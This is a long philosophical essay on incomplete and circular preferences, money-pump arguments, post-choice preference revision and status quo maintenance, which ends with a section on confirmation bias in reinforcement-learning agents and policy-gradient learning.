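The simplest policy is status quo maintenance, which means keeping what you have unless someone offers you something you strictly prefer to it. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) uses it to explain why people are reluctant to give up what they own. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting people's preferences change with their possessions. Mandler objects that this turns one person into several agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. Fixed but incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked against each other, would lead to the same behaviour. Gerasimou (2015) builds a formal model in which a single set of incomplete preferences produces the bias towards the status quo. If the preferences are complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

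It is easy to see why the policy is safe. Suppose Ines's strict preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. If she only ever swaps for a job she strictly prefers, each job is better than the one before, and so the last is better than all the others. She can't end up with a worse version of anything she has held. She doesn't need to remember her past jobs or know what offers are coming. (The coffee drinker gets no help, because she strictly prefers each cup the barista offers her.)

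Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that several supposed errors are consequences of this sensible policy. One is the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. *Choices without preferences* gives this some support with an experiment in which 470 students put a price on a university mug. Those who imagined selling it wanted at least $11.23 on average, while those who imagined buying it would pay at most $7.02. The rest imagined choosing between the mug and some money, without owning either. Some of them named the smallest sum they would take instead of the mug, which averaged $9.50, and others named the largest sum they would turn down for it, which averaged $7.36. These two averages should match if people know what a mug is worth to them. They differ even though nobody in this group owned the mug, which suggests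 that people hold back from choices they are unsure about, though no real money was at stake.

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, arrived at the same policy by imagining an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has complete preferences and a veto, so the committee trades only when nobody objects. Thornley pointed out that an agent following this policy can miss out on gains. If the recruiter plans to offer Ines the clinic job and then the hospital job again with a $500 raise, she refuses the clinic and never gets the raise.

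She can miss a gain even when no offer depends on an earlier one. Suppose she works half the week at the hospital and half at the clinic. One recruiter offers to replace her hospital post with a second clinic post for $500 more. Another offers to replace her clinic post with a hospital post for $500 more. She has no preference about either swap, so she refuses both. If she had accepted both, she would still be working half the week at each, for $1,000 more. Discussion of such missed gains goes back to Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

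### Remembering what one turned down

Under Thornley's memory rule, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one that it strictly prefers. Ines can now move to the clinic if she likes. But once she has turned down the hospital at full pay, she won't go back to it for $500 less, or even for one cent less.

The rule also blocks the Precaution Money Pump, in which Ines took a $500 pay cut because she feared that refusing might lead to a $1,000 one. Under the rule, someone who has turned down the hospital at $500 less will never take it at $1,000 less. Ines knows this about herself, so she can refuse the $500 cut without fearing the larger one.

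Thornley argues that following the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it has foresight. Suppose the agent turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C. It prefers A to B, so the rule leaves only C. Choosing C would go against a strict preference only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent with foresight would have foreseen this and would not have turned down A.

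Both of the main assumptions matter. The coffee drinker's preferences aren't transitive, and the rule makes her act against one of them to stop the barista from exploiting her. She gave up one lump for three and prefers one lump to two, so she must refuse to swap three lumps for two, even though she prefers two to three.

Ines can refuse a pay cut without knowing the offers in advance, as long as she remembers what she gave up. But a surprise can make the rule impossible to follow. Suppose the clinic closes soon after she moves there, and her only options are the hospital at $500 less and a care home job she likes even less. Both are worse than the job she turned down. She should clearly take the hospital job, so the rule needs an exception for such cases.

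### Judging the whole series

The memory rule only looks back, so it doesn't help Ines get the raise that would follow if she took the clinic job. Thornley's Caprice Rule covers that case too. It treats an agent with gaps as having several utility functions, one for each way of filling the gaps in. On one of Ines's, the clinic is worth $4,000 a year more than the hospital. On another, the hospital is worth $4,000 more, and the rest lie in between. The rule has two parts:

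1. Don't make a series of trades that ends in X if another available series ends in Y, where Y ranks at least as high as X on every utility function and higher on at least one.
2. Choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.

When the recruiter plans to offer a pay cut, Ines can end up at the hospital on full pay or at the clinic, but not at the hospital on less pay. When he plans to offer a raise, she can't end up at the hospital on her original pay, so she is certain to accept the clinic job, and can then either stay there or return to the hospital on higher pay. If she knew about both half-week swaps, she wouldn't refuse them both.

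Wentworth replied that an agent may plan well and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain series of trades as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the recruiter will return with the raise, and Ines thinks she would then accept it half the time. Taking the clinic job gives her a 25% chance of the hospital on higher pay and a 75% chance of staying at the clinic. She has no preference between that lottery and her present job, so neither choice is a mistake given what she knows. If she had no idea that a raise might follow, Thornley would compare missing it to not buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

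This is a fair defence of Ines's rationality, but it also means that someone who follows the rule but can't foresee the offers will miss raises that a better-informed person would get.

### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen proved in 2023 that an agent can have gaps and still avoid every loss it could have foreseen, however long and complicated the series of choices. The proof uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent lists the plans still open to it and narrows them down in two steps:

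1. It strikes out any plan that it strictly disprefers to another. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and one it has struck out, it strikes out the remaining plan too.
2. It then drops any plan that was less choiceworthy at an earlier point than another plan still on the list.

The agent can follow any plan that is left. Suppose Ines has moved to the clinic and can return to the hospital for $500 less. The first step allows both staying and returning, because she has no preference between them. The second step rules out returning, because moving and then returning for less was a bad plan from the start, when she could have kept the hospital job on full pay. Moving to the clinic and staying there was an acceptable plan, so only staying is left.

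By the theorem, an agent following this rule is never forced into a sure loss. It also never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, merely because it has no preference against doing so. Petersen proved this for agents that reconsider their plans at every step and for agents that predict their own later choices. It also holds for agents that stick to their first plan.

The proof relies on the agent never changing its view of which plans are acceptable. Each choice only removes alternatives, so if nothing beat a plan at the start, nothing beats it later. The agent has been following an acceptable plan, so at least one such plan is always open, and the second step drops any plan that wasn't acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore finish only with something that was acceptable from the beginning.

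Chance events complicate this, because a plan must specify what to do after each of them. For each of the agent's utility functions u, the value of a plan is

Σ P(event) · u(what the plan leads to after that event).

If the agent could do better after one event without changing what it does after the others, the sum would rise. So a plan that is unbeaten at the start remains unbeaten after each event. For agents that reconsider at every step, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards.

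The theorem doesn't require the agent's preferences to be fully transitive, but they can't be cyclic and must stay the same throughout. An agent that revises its preferences after choosing violates the last condition. It may still avoid losses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Is it just revision under another name?

Some commenters on Thornley's essay suspected that the memory rule was a way of completing preferences gradually. One asked how resolving always to choose the clinic over the worse hospital contract could differ from coming to prefer the clinic. Another thought that after enough choices, the agent's preferences would look complete from the outside. Wentworth similarly said that under the Caprice Rule, whenever the agent has no preference, its choice adds one, along with any others that follow from it.

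Thornley accepts this if a preference is just a reliable pattern of choice. But if preferring the clinic also means taking any chance to improve its odds, Ines can follow the memory rule without acquiring that preference.

One commenter replied that a trader could then exploit her with lotteries. Suppose that giving up the hospital job leads to a choice between two draws:

| | Clinic | Hospital at $500 less |
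|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Draw 2 | 20% | 80% |

If Ines doesn't care about the odds, she might take Draw 2. The memory rule allows this, because on one of her utility functions Draw 2 is worth $400 more than the job she gave up. Yet she could have done better by letting chance decide at the start, with a 75% chance of keeping her job and a 25% chance of going for Draw 1. That would have given her the same 20% chance of the clinic, a 75% chance of the hospital at full pay, and only a 5% chance of the hospital at $500 less.

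The Caprice Rule excludes Draw 2 if Ines counts such randomised plans among her options. But she then has to choose the draw with the better odds of the clinic, as she would if she preferred the clinic to the worse contract. So Thornley's distinction doesn't hold for the clinic and the worse contract, at least after Ines has given up the hospital on full pay. It still holds for the clinic and the hospital on full pay, because she has no reason to favour either in a draw between them.

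Thornley also replies that it matters when an agent fills the gaps in its preferences. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that a rational agent must complete all its preferences in advance. But under the memory rule, the agent fills a gap only if it meets choices arranged like a money pump. It could take a very long time to complete all its preferences this way, or never complete them.

Petersen argues that the gaps in an agent's preferences don't close when it knows its options. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may go to the water next time. Wentworth was not persuaded, because we predict or control an agent through what it does, and an agent that has settled on a plan acts as though it preferred that plan. Wentworth is right about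 a single series of choices, in which the mule behaves as though it preferred hay, but Petersen is right that this isn't so over several separate series.

Unexpected offers are harder for Petersen's proposal to handle. If Ines gives up the hospital for the clinic and then gets a surprise offer of the hospital at $500 less, she will reliably refuse it, although she has no preference between the two. But Petersen shows that when options fall into groups, with everything inside a group comparable and nothing comparable across groups, the agent always remains free to choose among the best options from each group.

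This limit doesn't apply to Ines, whose options don't form such groups. She can compare the hospital at its present pay with the hospital at $10,000 more. She can also compare the better-paid hospital job with the clinic, because the raise is large enough to settle the choice. But she can't compare the clinic with the hospital at its present pay. Petersen's limit would apply only if no raise could make the hospital comparable with the clinic.

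### Would the agent sign its gaps away?

Wentworth later changed his mind about agents with gaps in their preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such an agent would do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences. As an example, they imagine sharing a pizza where each of them can veto any change of topping.

| | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility |
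|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose that on 60 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 30 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Because they veto every swap, they eat 60 mushroom pizzas and 30 anchovy pizzas.

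They could instead sign a contract. Lorell gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni, and on a random half of the evenings Wentworth gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. On average, they now eat 30 pizzas of each kind. That is as much anchovy as before, with 30 pepperoni pizzas replacing 30 mushroom ones, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to keep making such commitments until it acts like an expected utility maximiser.

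They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The two diners look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They must also agree on how often each offer will come, or they may not find odds that suit them both.

Thornley's main reply is that the argument covers only agents that keep what they have unless they prefer what is offered. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and foresees the offers will swap mushroom for anchovy without any contract, and may then swap anchovy for pepperoni. Either way, it won't be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. If it doesn't foresee the offers, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Petersen's theorem supports this reply, because an agent that already avoids every foreseeable loss can't expect a commitment to bring it a sure gain.

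The argument works better if someone who can see ahead designs an agent that can't. But Thornley shows that completing the agent's preferences may not help even then. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B will face one of two situations, each with a 50% chance. In one, choosing B would later give it the chance to get A+, and in the other, choosing A would later give it the chance to get B+. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of making the wrong choice is

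0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. The designer gains nothing by making it always choose A or always choose B. If the first situation had a 60% chance, making it always choose B would reduce its chance of a wrong choice, but only to 40%. To do better, the designer would have to give it foresight, and then it could use the Caprice Rule.

Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If Ines came to prefer the clinic, she would choose it, and that choice would not be wrong by her present preferences. The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson disagrees, arguing that closing a gap can lead to other choices that look bad by the agent's present preferences. Unless he is right, an agent that could protect itself with the memory rule might still let post-choice revision close its gaps.

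### What it costs to remember

One of Thornley's commenters pointed out that remembering past choices uses resources the agent might spend better elsewhere. Ines's record could be fairly short. Once she has turned down the hospital at full pay, she can forget having turned it down at lower pay, because anything worse than the lower-paid job is also worse than the full-paid one. But if jobs differ in many ways, the record could become long, and she might forget something in it.

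Simulations for *Choices without preferences* show how much forgetting can matter. Each simulated agent held two goods, which differed in two qualities, and preferred one good to another only if the first was better in both. In each of 50 rounds, it could swap one of its goods for a new one picked at random. The researchers gave the same offers to two agents with the same preferences but different policies, repeated each comparison a million times, and counted how often one agent ended up clearly better off.

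One agent practised status quo maintenance. Another followed precedent, choosing at random when it had no preference and then sticking to its past choices and whatever they implied. With perfect memory, the agent that followed precedent did clearly better than the first in 0.34% of runs and never clearly worse. So in this setting, status quo maintenance rarely misses a gain like the one from Ines's two half-week swaps.

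When the agent had a 1% chance of losing each precedent in each round, staying put sometimes did better, and at 10% its advantage was much larger. The researchers did not test the memory rule, but it also depends on a reliable record, so forgetting would probably weaken it too.

They suggest that an agent could follow precedent with less memory by storing only the highest and lowest weights on one quality that fit all its past choices. Ines would keep two numbers, the most and the least that a shorter journey could be worth to her, and each new choice would bring them closer together. She would still be completing her preferences, but unlike post-choice revision, this would keep her consistent with all her earlier choices.

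The table compares the policies with item revision when the recruiter first offers Ines the clinic and then offers her the hospital back.

| | If he offers $500 less | If he offers $500 more | What she relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo maintenance | She never leaves the hospital | She misses the raise | Knowing what she has |
| Memory rule | She won't return for less | She may miss the raise | Remembering what she turned down |
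| Caprice Rule | She won't return for less | She never stays on her old pay | Knowing what offers may come |
| Item revision | She won't return if the shift is large enough | She may miss the raise | A large enough shift |

If Ines's preferences had shifted by only $1,500, she might still have accepted the pay cut. The memory rule works without any minimum shift. It also prevents the gradual move from the hospital to the clinic to the care home, in which each swap looked acceptable and revising her preferences then hid the loss. Under the rule, she uses her original preferences to compare the care home with the hospital job she gave up, and refuses the move.

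Revision might still protect Ines if she forgot what she had turned down, but status quo maintenance would too, without changing her preferences. If she also can't predict what recruiters will offer, staying put protects her more reliably than revision does, though she will miss some raises.

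## Is an agent that approves of every outcome protected, or does it only stop counting the loss?

With a shift of 50 cents, the coffee drinker pays the barista 20 cents, ends up with two lumps and stops trading. She is happy with her cup. But she began with one lump, which she preferred to two by $1, and could have kept it for free. Whether the revision saved her from a loss or only hid one depends on how we measure the loss.

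The table compares where the barista's three offers leave her with what she would have had if she had refused them all.

| | Shift of 30 cents | Shift of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| What she ends up with | One lump, 30 cents poorer | Two lumps, 20 cents poorer |
| By her original preferences | 30 cents worse off | $1.20 worse off |
| By her revised preferences | 30 cents worse off | 80 cents better off |
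| By what she wants throughout (money, taste, less sugar) | 30 cents worse off | 20 cents worse off, with more sugar and no better taste |

With a shift of 30 cents, the standards give the same result, because her preferences are back where they started by the end of the lap. With a shift of 50 cents, the trades look like a bargain only by her revised preferences. Those preferences are a poor guide, since with a large enough shift she would have been just as pleased with three lumps.

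Her original preferences have a different weakness, which is that they run in a circle, so whichever cup she gets, she originally preferred another. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that we can't even use such preferences to explain what is wrong with being money-pumped. Suppose the coffee drinker can have one, two or three lumps for free, or pay 10 cents for one lump. She likes the 10-cent cup more than one of the other options and less than the other two, and the same is true of the free cup with two lumps. Thoma concludes that no rule based only on her preferences between cups could allow her to take the free cup with two lumps but forbid her to pay for one lump.

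That goes too far, because *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a rule that does both. The rule forbids option A if the agent prefers some option B both to A and to everything that A beats. This excludes the 10-cent cup, since she prefers the free cup with one lump both to that cup and to two lumps. The rule allows all three free cups, so it can identify plain waste without settling which free cup she should have.

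Thoma proposes looking instead at what people want from the things they choose. Someone might prefer one apartment to another because it is bigger or has a nicer view. These simpler desires, for space or a view, can stay the same while the preference between the apartments changes. On this approach, a series of choices is irrational if the person's desires would have supported every step of another series that left them with the same thing plus more of something they want, such as money, free time or dignity.

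By this standard, the coffee drinker has wasted her 20 cents, because she can't taste the difference between one lump and two and has only bought extra sugar. But if Ines moves to the clinic at no charge and comes to prefer it, she has traded some pay for a shorter journey, and her new preference doesn't make her overlook any waste.

### Gustafsson's case against revision

Some people reply to money-pump arguments that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson examines six versions of this reply. In one, which he calls the Revision Approach, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan at every later choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker would plan to refuse all three offers. She would then prefer her one-lump cup to everything the barista could offer and keep it for free.

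Gustafsson makes three objections:

1. If people with certain preferences have to adopt different ones to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational. The pump has failed, but the argument against the preferences has succeeded.
2. The coffee drinker could refuse the first offer with or without adopting the plan. If adopting it is possible, it is a further option and belongs in the decision tree, the diagram of all the choices open to her. The original scheme had no such option, so the approach doesn't show how she could escape that scheme.
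3. Once the option is in the tree, it can come at a cost. If the cost is high enough, she will reject the option by the preferences she has now, and she will be back in the original scheme.

Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they force people to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't help to reply that changing one's mind usually involves no loss.

These objections concern someone who revises their preferences by adopting a plan. In post-choice revision, the agent only chooses, and its preferences then change whether it wants them to or not. This affects the objection about the decision tree, because if every refusal changes the coffee drinker's preferences, she cannot refuse without revising them, and there is no further option to add to the tree.

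The objection that revising leaves her worse off fails for the same reason. If it does, then so does every refusal, and she can't keep her first cup without a loss. The scheme is then no longer a money pump. Her preferences aren't responsible for the loss, though the barista may be robbing her.

Gustafsson could answer that his principle applies to preferences, whoever has them. Another customer might have the same circle of preferences but no habit of revising them. That customer would pay the barista, so on Gustafsson's principle the preferences are irrational, even in someone whose habit protects her. Similarly, a driver with poor eyesight still sees badly even if her car brakes by itself to prevent a crash.

 

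The objection that the old preferences must have been irrational applies no matter how they were revised, but only if the agent had no other way to avoid exploitation. That is plausible for circles of preferences, since the Upfront Money Pump works even on people who look ahead. It is less plausible for gaps, because Ines can keep her gap and protect herself with the memory rule.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of following a plan as long as one doesn't prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument against gaps if rationality required it. But he doesn't think rationality requires it, because he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan once the better alternatives are gone. Even if he is right, someone who follows the policy anyway keeps her money without having to revise her preferences.

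He also rejects the idea that people have gaps until they face a choice, and then reasonably fill them. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two things a certain way if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator has a method for working out sums whose answers it hasn't stored. If Ines simply hadn't finished thinking about the two jobs, she may have had a preference all along. She has a gap only if she would still lack a preference after comparing them fully.

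### Keeping the money and answering the argument

Revising its preferences after a choice can stop an agent from losing money to a money pump. It doesn't rebut a money-pump argument, though, because that would require showing that nothing was wrong with the agent's original preferences.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy separates the two by returning to the candidate with the three contracts. Suppose the dean can't manipulate him, so he needs no precautions. His preferences still prevent him from making a satisfying choice, because whichever contract he takes, he prefers another. For Levy, this makes him irrational even without the threat of exploitation. If so, revising his preferences after he has chosen may leave him satisfied with his contract, but it gives him no basis for choosing one.

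Thoma draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. Whatever people with circular preferences choose, they prefer something else to it, but this may only show that they need a different rule for choosing. One such rule lets them take any option in the circle, as long as they prefer nothing outside the circle to it. A person with circular preferences among three decent apartments could take any of them, but not a windowless one with a two-hour commute. If that is a reasonable way to choose, the candidate's preferences needn't be irrational, and he needn't revise them to answer Levy's charge.

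*Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. It compares a money pump that works on people who look ahead with a series of bets that exploits people whose beliefs are inconsistent over time. Both schemes need a persistent opponent. Someone who knows that wine makes her overconfident may foresee in the afternoon that she will accept bad bets that evening. She isn't irrational in the afternoon just because she can be exploited.

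### Better off by whose preferences?

Mandler thinks that if preferences change with what people hold, we have no way to tell whether revising them helps the agent. Suppose Ines would come to prefer whichever job she took, at the hospital or the clinic. If she then switches, she is worse off by her old preferences and better off by her new ones, and there is no obvious reason to judge by one set rather than the other.

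Mandler adds that many claims about people's preferences then become impossible to test. If Ines prefers the hospital on Monday and the clinic on Friday, an economist can't tell whether she is inconsistent or her preferences have changed. It also becomes harder to predict when people will give up a way of choosing, because nobody can tell whether it harms them.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that welfare judgments can survive changing preferences if, and only if, the preferences are adaptive. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers Y to X while living with X will still prefer Y after getting used to it. An improvement sequence is a series of moves, each of which the person prefers at the time. Under certain conditions, von Weizsäcker proves, people with adaptive preferences can't follow an improvement sequence back to where they began. It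 is then possible to give every option x a fixed number V(x), where

V(y) > V(x) means that an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

This would give economists a standard that stays the same when preferences change. It would also seem to show that an agent that always approves of its last move is safe from being led in circles.

The conditions matter, however. Suppose Ines's ranking of three jobs depends on where she works.

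| Where she works | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Clinic, hospital, care home |
| Clinic | Care home, clinic, hospital |
| Care home | Hospital, care home, clinic |

None of these rankings is circular, and after every move up her ranking she prefers her new job to the one she has just left. But if each move is worth more than $100 to her, the recruiter can charge her $100 each time to move from the hospital to the clinic, then to the care home, then back to the hospital, which leaves her $300 poorer even though she approved of every move.

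The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes, among other things, that people are never satiated, meaning there is always something they would like better. That assumption fails here because one of the three jobs is always best. Item revision alone also couldn't produce these rankings, because taking the clinic job made the care home more attractive to her as well. Perhaps working in a small clinic gave her a taste for getting to know her patients. But the example shows that being glad of each choice isn't enough to protect her if her other preferences are changing too.

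V also can't always rank two outcomes. If Ines prefers whichever job she already has, at the hospital or the clinic, then neither move is an improvement when she makes it. Unless some longer route connects the two jobs, we can't use V to determine which is better for her.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the best-known account of preferences that adapt to circumstances. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought people don't notice this kind of change happening, and that if they have stopped wanting what they can't have, we shouldn't judge how well they are doing by whether they get what they want.

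Jon Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from learning by asking whether the change in preference would reverse. Someone who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like. But if she would prefer the country again as soon as she moved back, she has probably only adapted. By this test, an agent that would have come to like whatever it picked hasn't learned anything from picking it.

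The fox in the fable loses nothing by despising grapes he could never have eaten, but a person who revises her preferences after a choice may get another chance at what she rejected. Ines may still be able to return to the hospital, and if she has talked herself out of it, she could turn down an offer that would have suited her better. Her revised preference is harmless only while the rejected option stays out of reach, and an agent faces a money pump precisely when someone offers that option again.

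In the main defence of such preferences, *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many of them are rational and worth acting on, and that we can tell which by asking what the person thinks of the preference. Ines might know that she warmed to the clinic because she took the job, and be content with that. The coffee subscriber might feel differently if she learned that the website had ticked the box to charge her more later.

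This test gives due weight to the agent's own judgment, but the agent can judge only with the mind it has now. If revision has changed only how Ines ranks the two jobs, she can still check the ranking against what she wants from a job. If it has also changed what she wants, so that she no longer cares about pay, the change that produced the ranking will also make her approve of it.

*Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (Nebel, 2015) offers another reason to accept some of these preferences. It discusses a view on which it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist over equally valuable replacements. This could justify Ines in keeping a job she has come to value. But it would justify her just as well if an agency had placed her in it, so the view supports attachment to what one has, whether or not one chose it.

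### Does an agent have to care about being stable?

Thoma asks whether people who simply want to satisfy their desires have any reason to avoid circular preferences. The main example is a choice between three apartments with the same rent.

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| Apartment B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Apartment C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

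A tenant who prefers whichever apartment is better in two of the three respects will prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A rental agency can move her from A to B, then to C, and then back to A for a fee of $25. She has wasted $25, whatever she thinks of the apartments.

Thoma points out that following the usual advice to adopt a non-circular ranking is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect her. It isn't sufficient because her ranking might change. She could rank C above B and B above A when the agency makes its first two offers, then rank A above both by the time it makes the last. Neither ranking is circular, but she still pays the $25.

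She doesn't need such a ranking either. There may be no single correct way to weigh size against view and commute, so her desires may support several rankings equally well. She could keep her circular preferences and act against one of them when the agency asks for money. Or, if a preference is just a disposition to choose, she could change that disposition long enough to refuse the offer. Either way, she keeps her $25 without doing anything her desires rule out.

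According to Thoma, a desire for stable choice dispositions could tip the balance against circular preferences. An agent with this desire wants to choose the same way between the same two apartments whenever the choice comes up. She can't rely on a well-timed change of mind, so the only stable way for her to avoid the pump is to have no circular preferences. To justify always picking the top-ranked option from a longer list, Thoma needs the agent to have a related desire, that adding an apartment she won't take shouldn't change which one she does take.

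Many people probably want to be settled in this way. But a theory of how to satisfy one's desires can't determine which desires people should have, so Thoma concludes that these core requirements of decision theory apply only to agents that want stability. Gustafsson would probably resist making so much depend on whether an agent wants stability. He thinks it is irrational to care about keeping to a past plan for its own sake, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally want, which is the kind of restriction Thoma tries to avoid.

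Whether it is a mistake to reverse a choice at a loss may also depend on whether the agent wants to be stable. In a story from the philosopher John Broome, which Thoma retells, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham can't compare obeying God with saving Isaac. He starts up the mountain, changes his mind halfway and goes home. Each decision seems permissible when he makes it, yet he has lost Isaac's trust, which he would have kept by staying at home. Ines is in the same position if she leaves the hospital and returns for $500 less. If she wants to be stable, her first choice gives her a reason not to go back. Without that desire, it is less clear that she has made a mistake, though she has still lost the $500.

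An agent that doesn't care about its own stability is free to revise its preferences after choosing or keep them, and it has no reason to object if they change. But if it wants money throughout, it still has a reason not to waste any, even if it comes to like the outcome.

Such an agent also has to recognise each pump in time to change course. Thoma notes that people often don't know what offers are coming and forget which ones they have had, and that a stable, non-circular ranking would protect them anyway. The argument excludes this advantage by assuming that the agent is certain of everything, including what it will forget. Few real agents are that certain, so even one that doesn't value stability for its own sake may have a practical reason to settle its preferences.

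An agent that does want stability could welcome a revision that fills a gap, as Ines's does, but not one that reverses an existing preference, as the coffee drinker's does.

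## Do learning algorithms and language models favour their own past choices?

We can only guess why Ines warmed to the clinic, but we can read the rule that changes a learning algorithm's preferences. Some common rules lead an agent to favour whatever it has already chosen, and in certain tasks such an agent earns more reward than one that learns without bias. Language models also tend to keep an answer when it is shown to them as their own. It is less clear that they come to prefer what they choose, because researchers have mostly tested them on factual questions and political opinions, not on choices like Ines's.

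### Learning more from good news

Suppose an AI system orders parts from two suppliers and learns how reliable they are. A delivery on time counts as a reward of 1, and a late one as 0. After each order, the system finds out how its chosen supplier did and how the other would have done. It keeps an estimate V of each supplier's value and updates it with the delta rule, a standard rule in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards):

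new V = V + α · (R − V).

R is the reward, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards R. With a small α, each estimate settles close to the share of orders that the supplier delivers on time.

*A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) studies an agent with two learning rates. The agent uses the higher rate, αC, for outcomes that support its choice, and the lower rate, αD, for outcomes that count against it.

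| | New estimate if the outcome is better than expected | New estimate if the outcome is worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | V + αC · (R − V) | V + αD · (R − V) |
| Rejected option | V + αD · (R − V) | V + αC · (R − V) |

This is confirmatory updating. Suppose both suppliers deliver on time half the time, both estimates start at 0.5, αC is 0.3 and αD is 0.1. The chosen supplier's estimate rises to 0.65 if it delivers on time and falls only to 0.45 if it is late, for an average of 0.55. The rejected supplier's estimate rises to 0.55 or falls to 0.35, for an average of 0.45. After one order, the two estimates differ by 0.10 on average, even though the suppliers are equally good.

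People seem to learn in a similar way. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that people who saw the results of both options learned more from results that favoured their own choice.

Lefebvre and colleagues simulated agents choosing repeatedly between two options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with its own probability. The agents usually took the option they rated higher, but their choices were noisy. The chance of choosing option 1 was

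1 / (1 + exp((V₂ − V₁) / β)),

where a larger β means more noise. Over 1,024 choices with fixed probabilities, the researchers compared the best confirmatory agent with one that simply averaged all the payouts it had seen. The confirmatory agent earned 1.6% more when β was 0.1, 4.6% more when it was 0.2 and 5.5% more when it was 0.3.

The averaging agent had more accurate estimates but earned less than the biased agent, because the bias pushes the two estimates apart and makes the agent less likely to pick the worse option by chance. In one simulation, the better option gave a reward 65% of the time and the worse one 35%. The biased agent came to value the better option at about 0.8 and undervalued the worse one. When β is 0.2, widening the gap between the estimates from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of picking the better option from 82% to 95%. The advantage persisted when the probabilities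 drifted or suddenly swapped, and when there were more than two options. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports a similar benefit for agents that learn together.

The bias therefore protects an agent from its own noise, not from a trader. It brings no benefit if the agent always takes the option it rates higher, makes only a handful of choices, or is so noisy that its choices are nearly random. The agent must also see what the rejected option would have paid, which Ines doesn't. According to Lefebvre and colleagues, earlier work found that when agents see only the result of their own choice, whether it helps to learn more from good news or from bad news depends on the reward probabilities.

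Too strong a bias can also trap an agent into believing that the worse option is better. For an agent that always takes the option it rates higher, Lefebvre and colleagues derive the ratio of αC to αD above which this can happen:

critical ratio = √[(1/p₋ − 1) / (1/p₊ − 1)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the better and the worse option pay. With chances of 65% and 35%, the critical ratio is about 1.9. With 90% and 10%, it is 9, because the evidence against a mistaken belief is much stronger.

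When the two options are equally good, the critical ratio is 1, so any confirmatory bias can entrench an arbitrary favourite. The purchasing system's ratio is 3. If it always orders from the supplier it rates higher, its estimates will stay around 0.75 for its favourite and 0.25 for the other until an unusual run of luck reverses them. A trader would find it hard to charge this system repeatedly for switching back and forth, but the system would also refuse a discount from the other supplier that it ought to take.

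### Two equal actions and a lucky start

Confirmatory updating requires outcomes that are better or worse than expected, but an agent trained with a policy-gradient method can come to favour its past choices even if both options always give the same reward. These methods directly adjust the agent's chances of taking each action, without estimating what the actions are worth. In the simplest version, a reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took.

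Suppose the agent chooses action A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise chooses B. Both actions always earn a reward of R. After each choice, the method changes θ by

+η · R · (1 − p) if the agent chose A, and −η · R · p if it chose B,

where η sets the size of the steps. The average change is

p · ηR(1 − p) − (1 − p) · ηRp = 0.

So on average the updates don't push θ towards either action, but each update favours the action the agent has just taken. If η and R are both 1 and the agent starts at 50%, choosing A five times in a row raises its chance of choosing A to 62%, then 71%, 76%, 80% and 83%. The chance that its first five choices are all the same is therefore 27%, compared with 6% for a fair coin.

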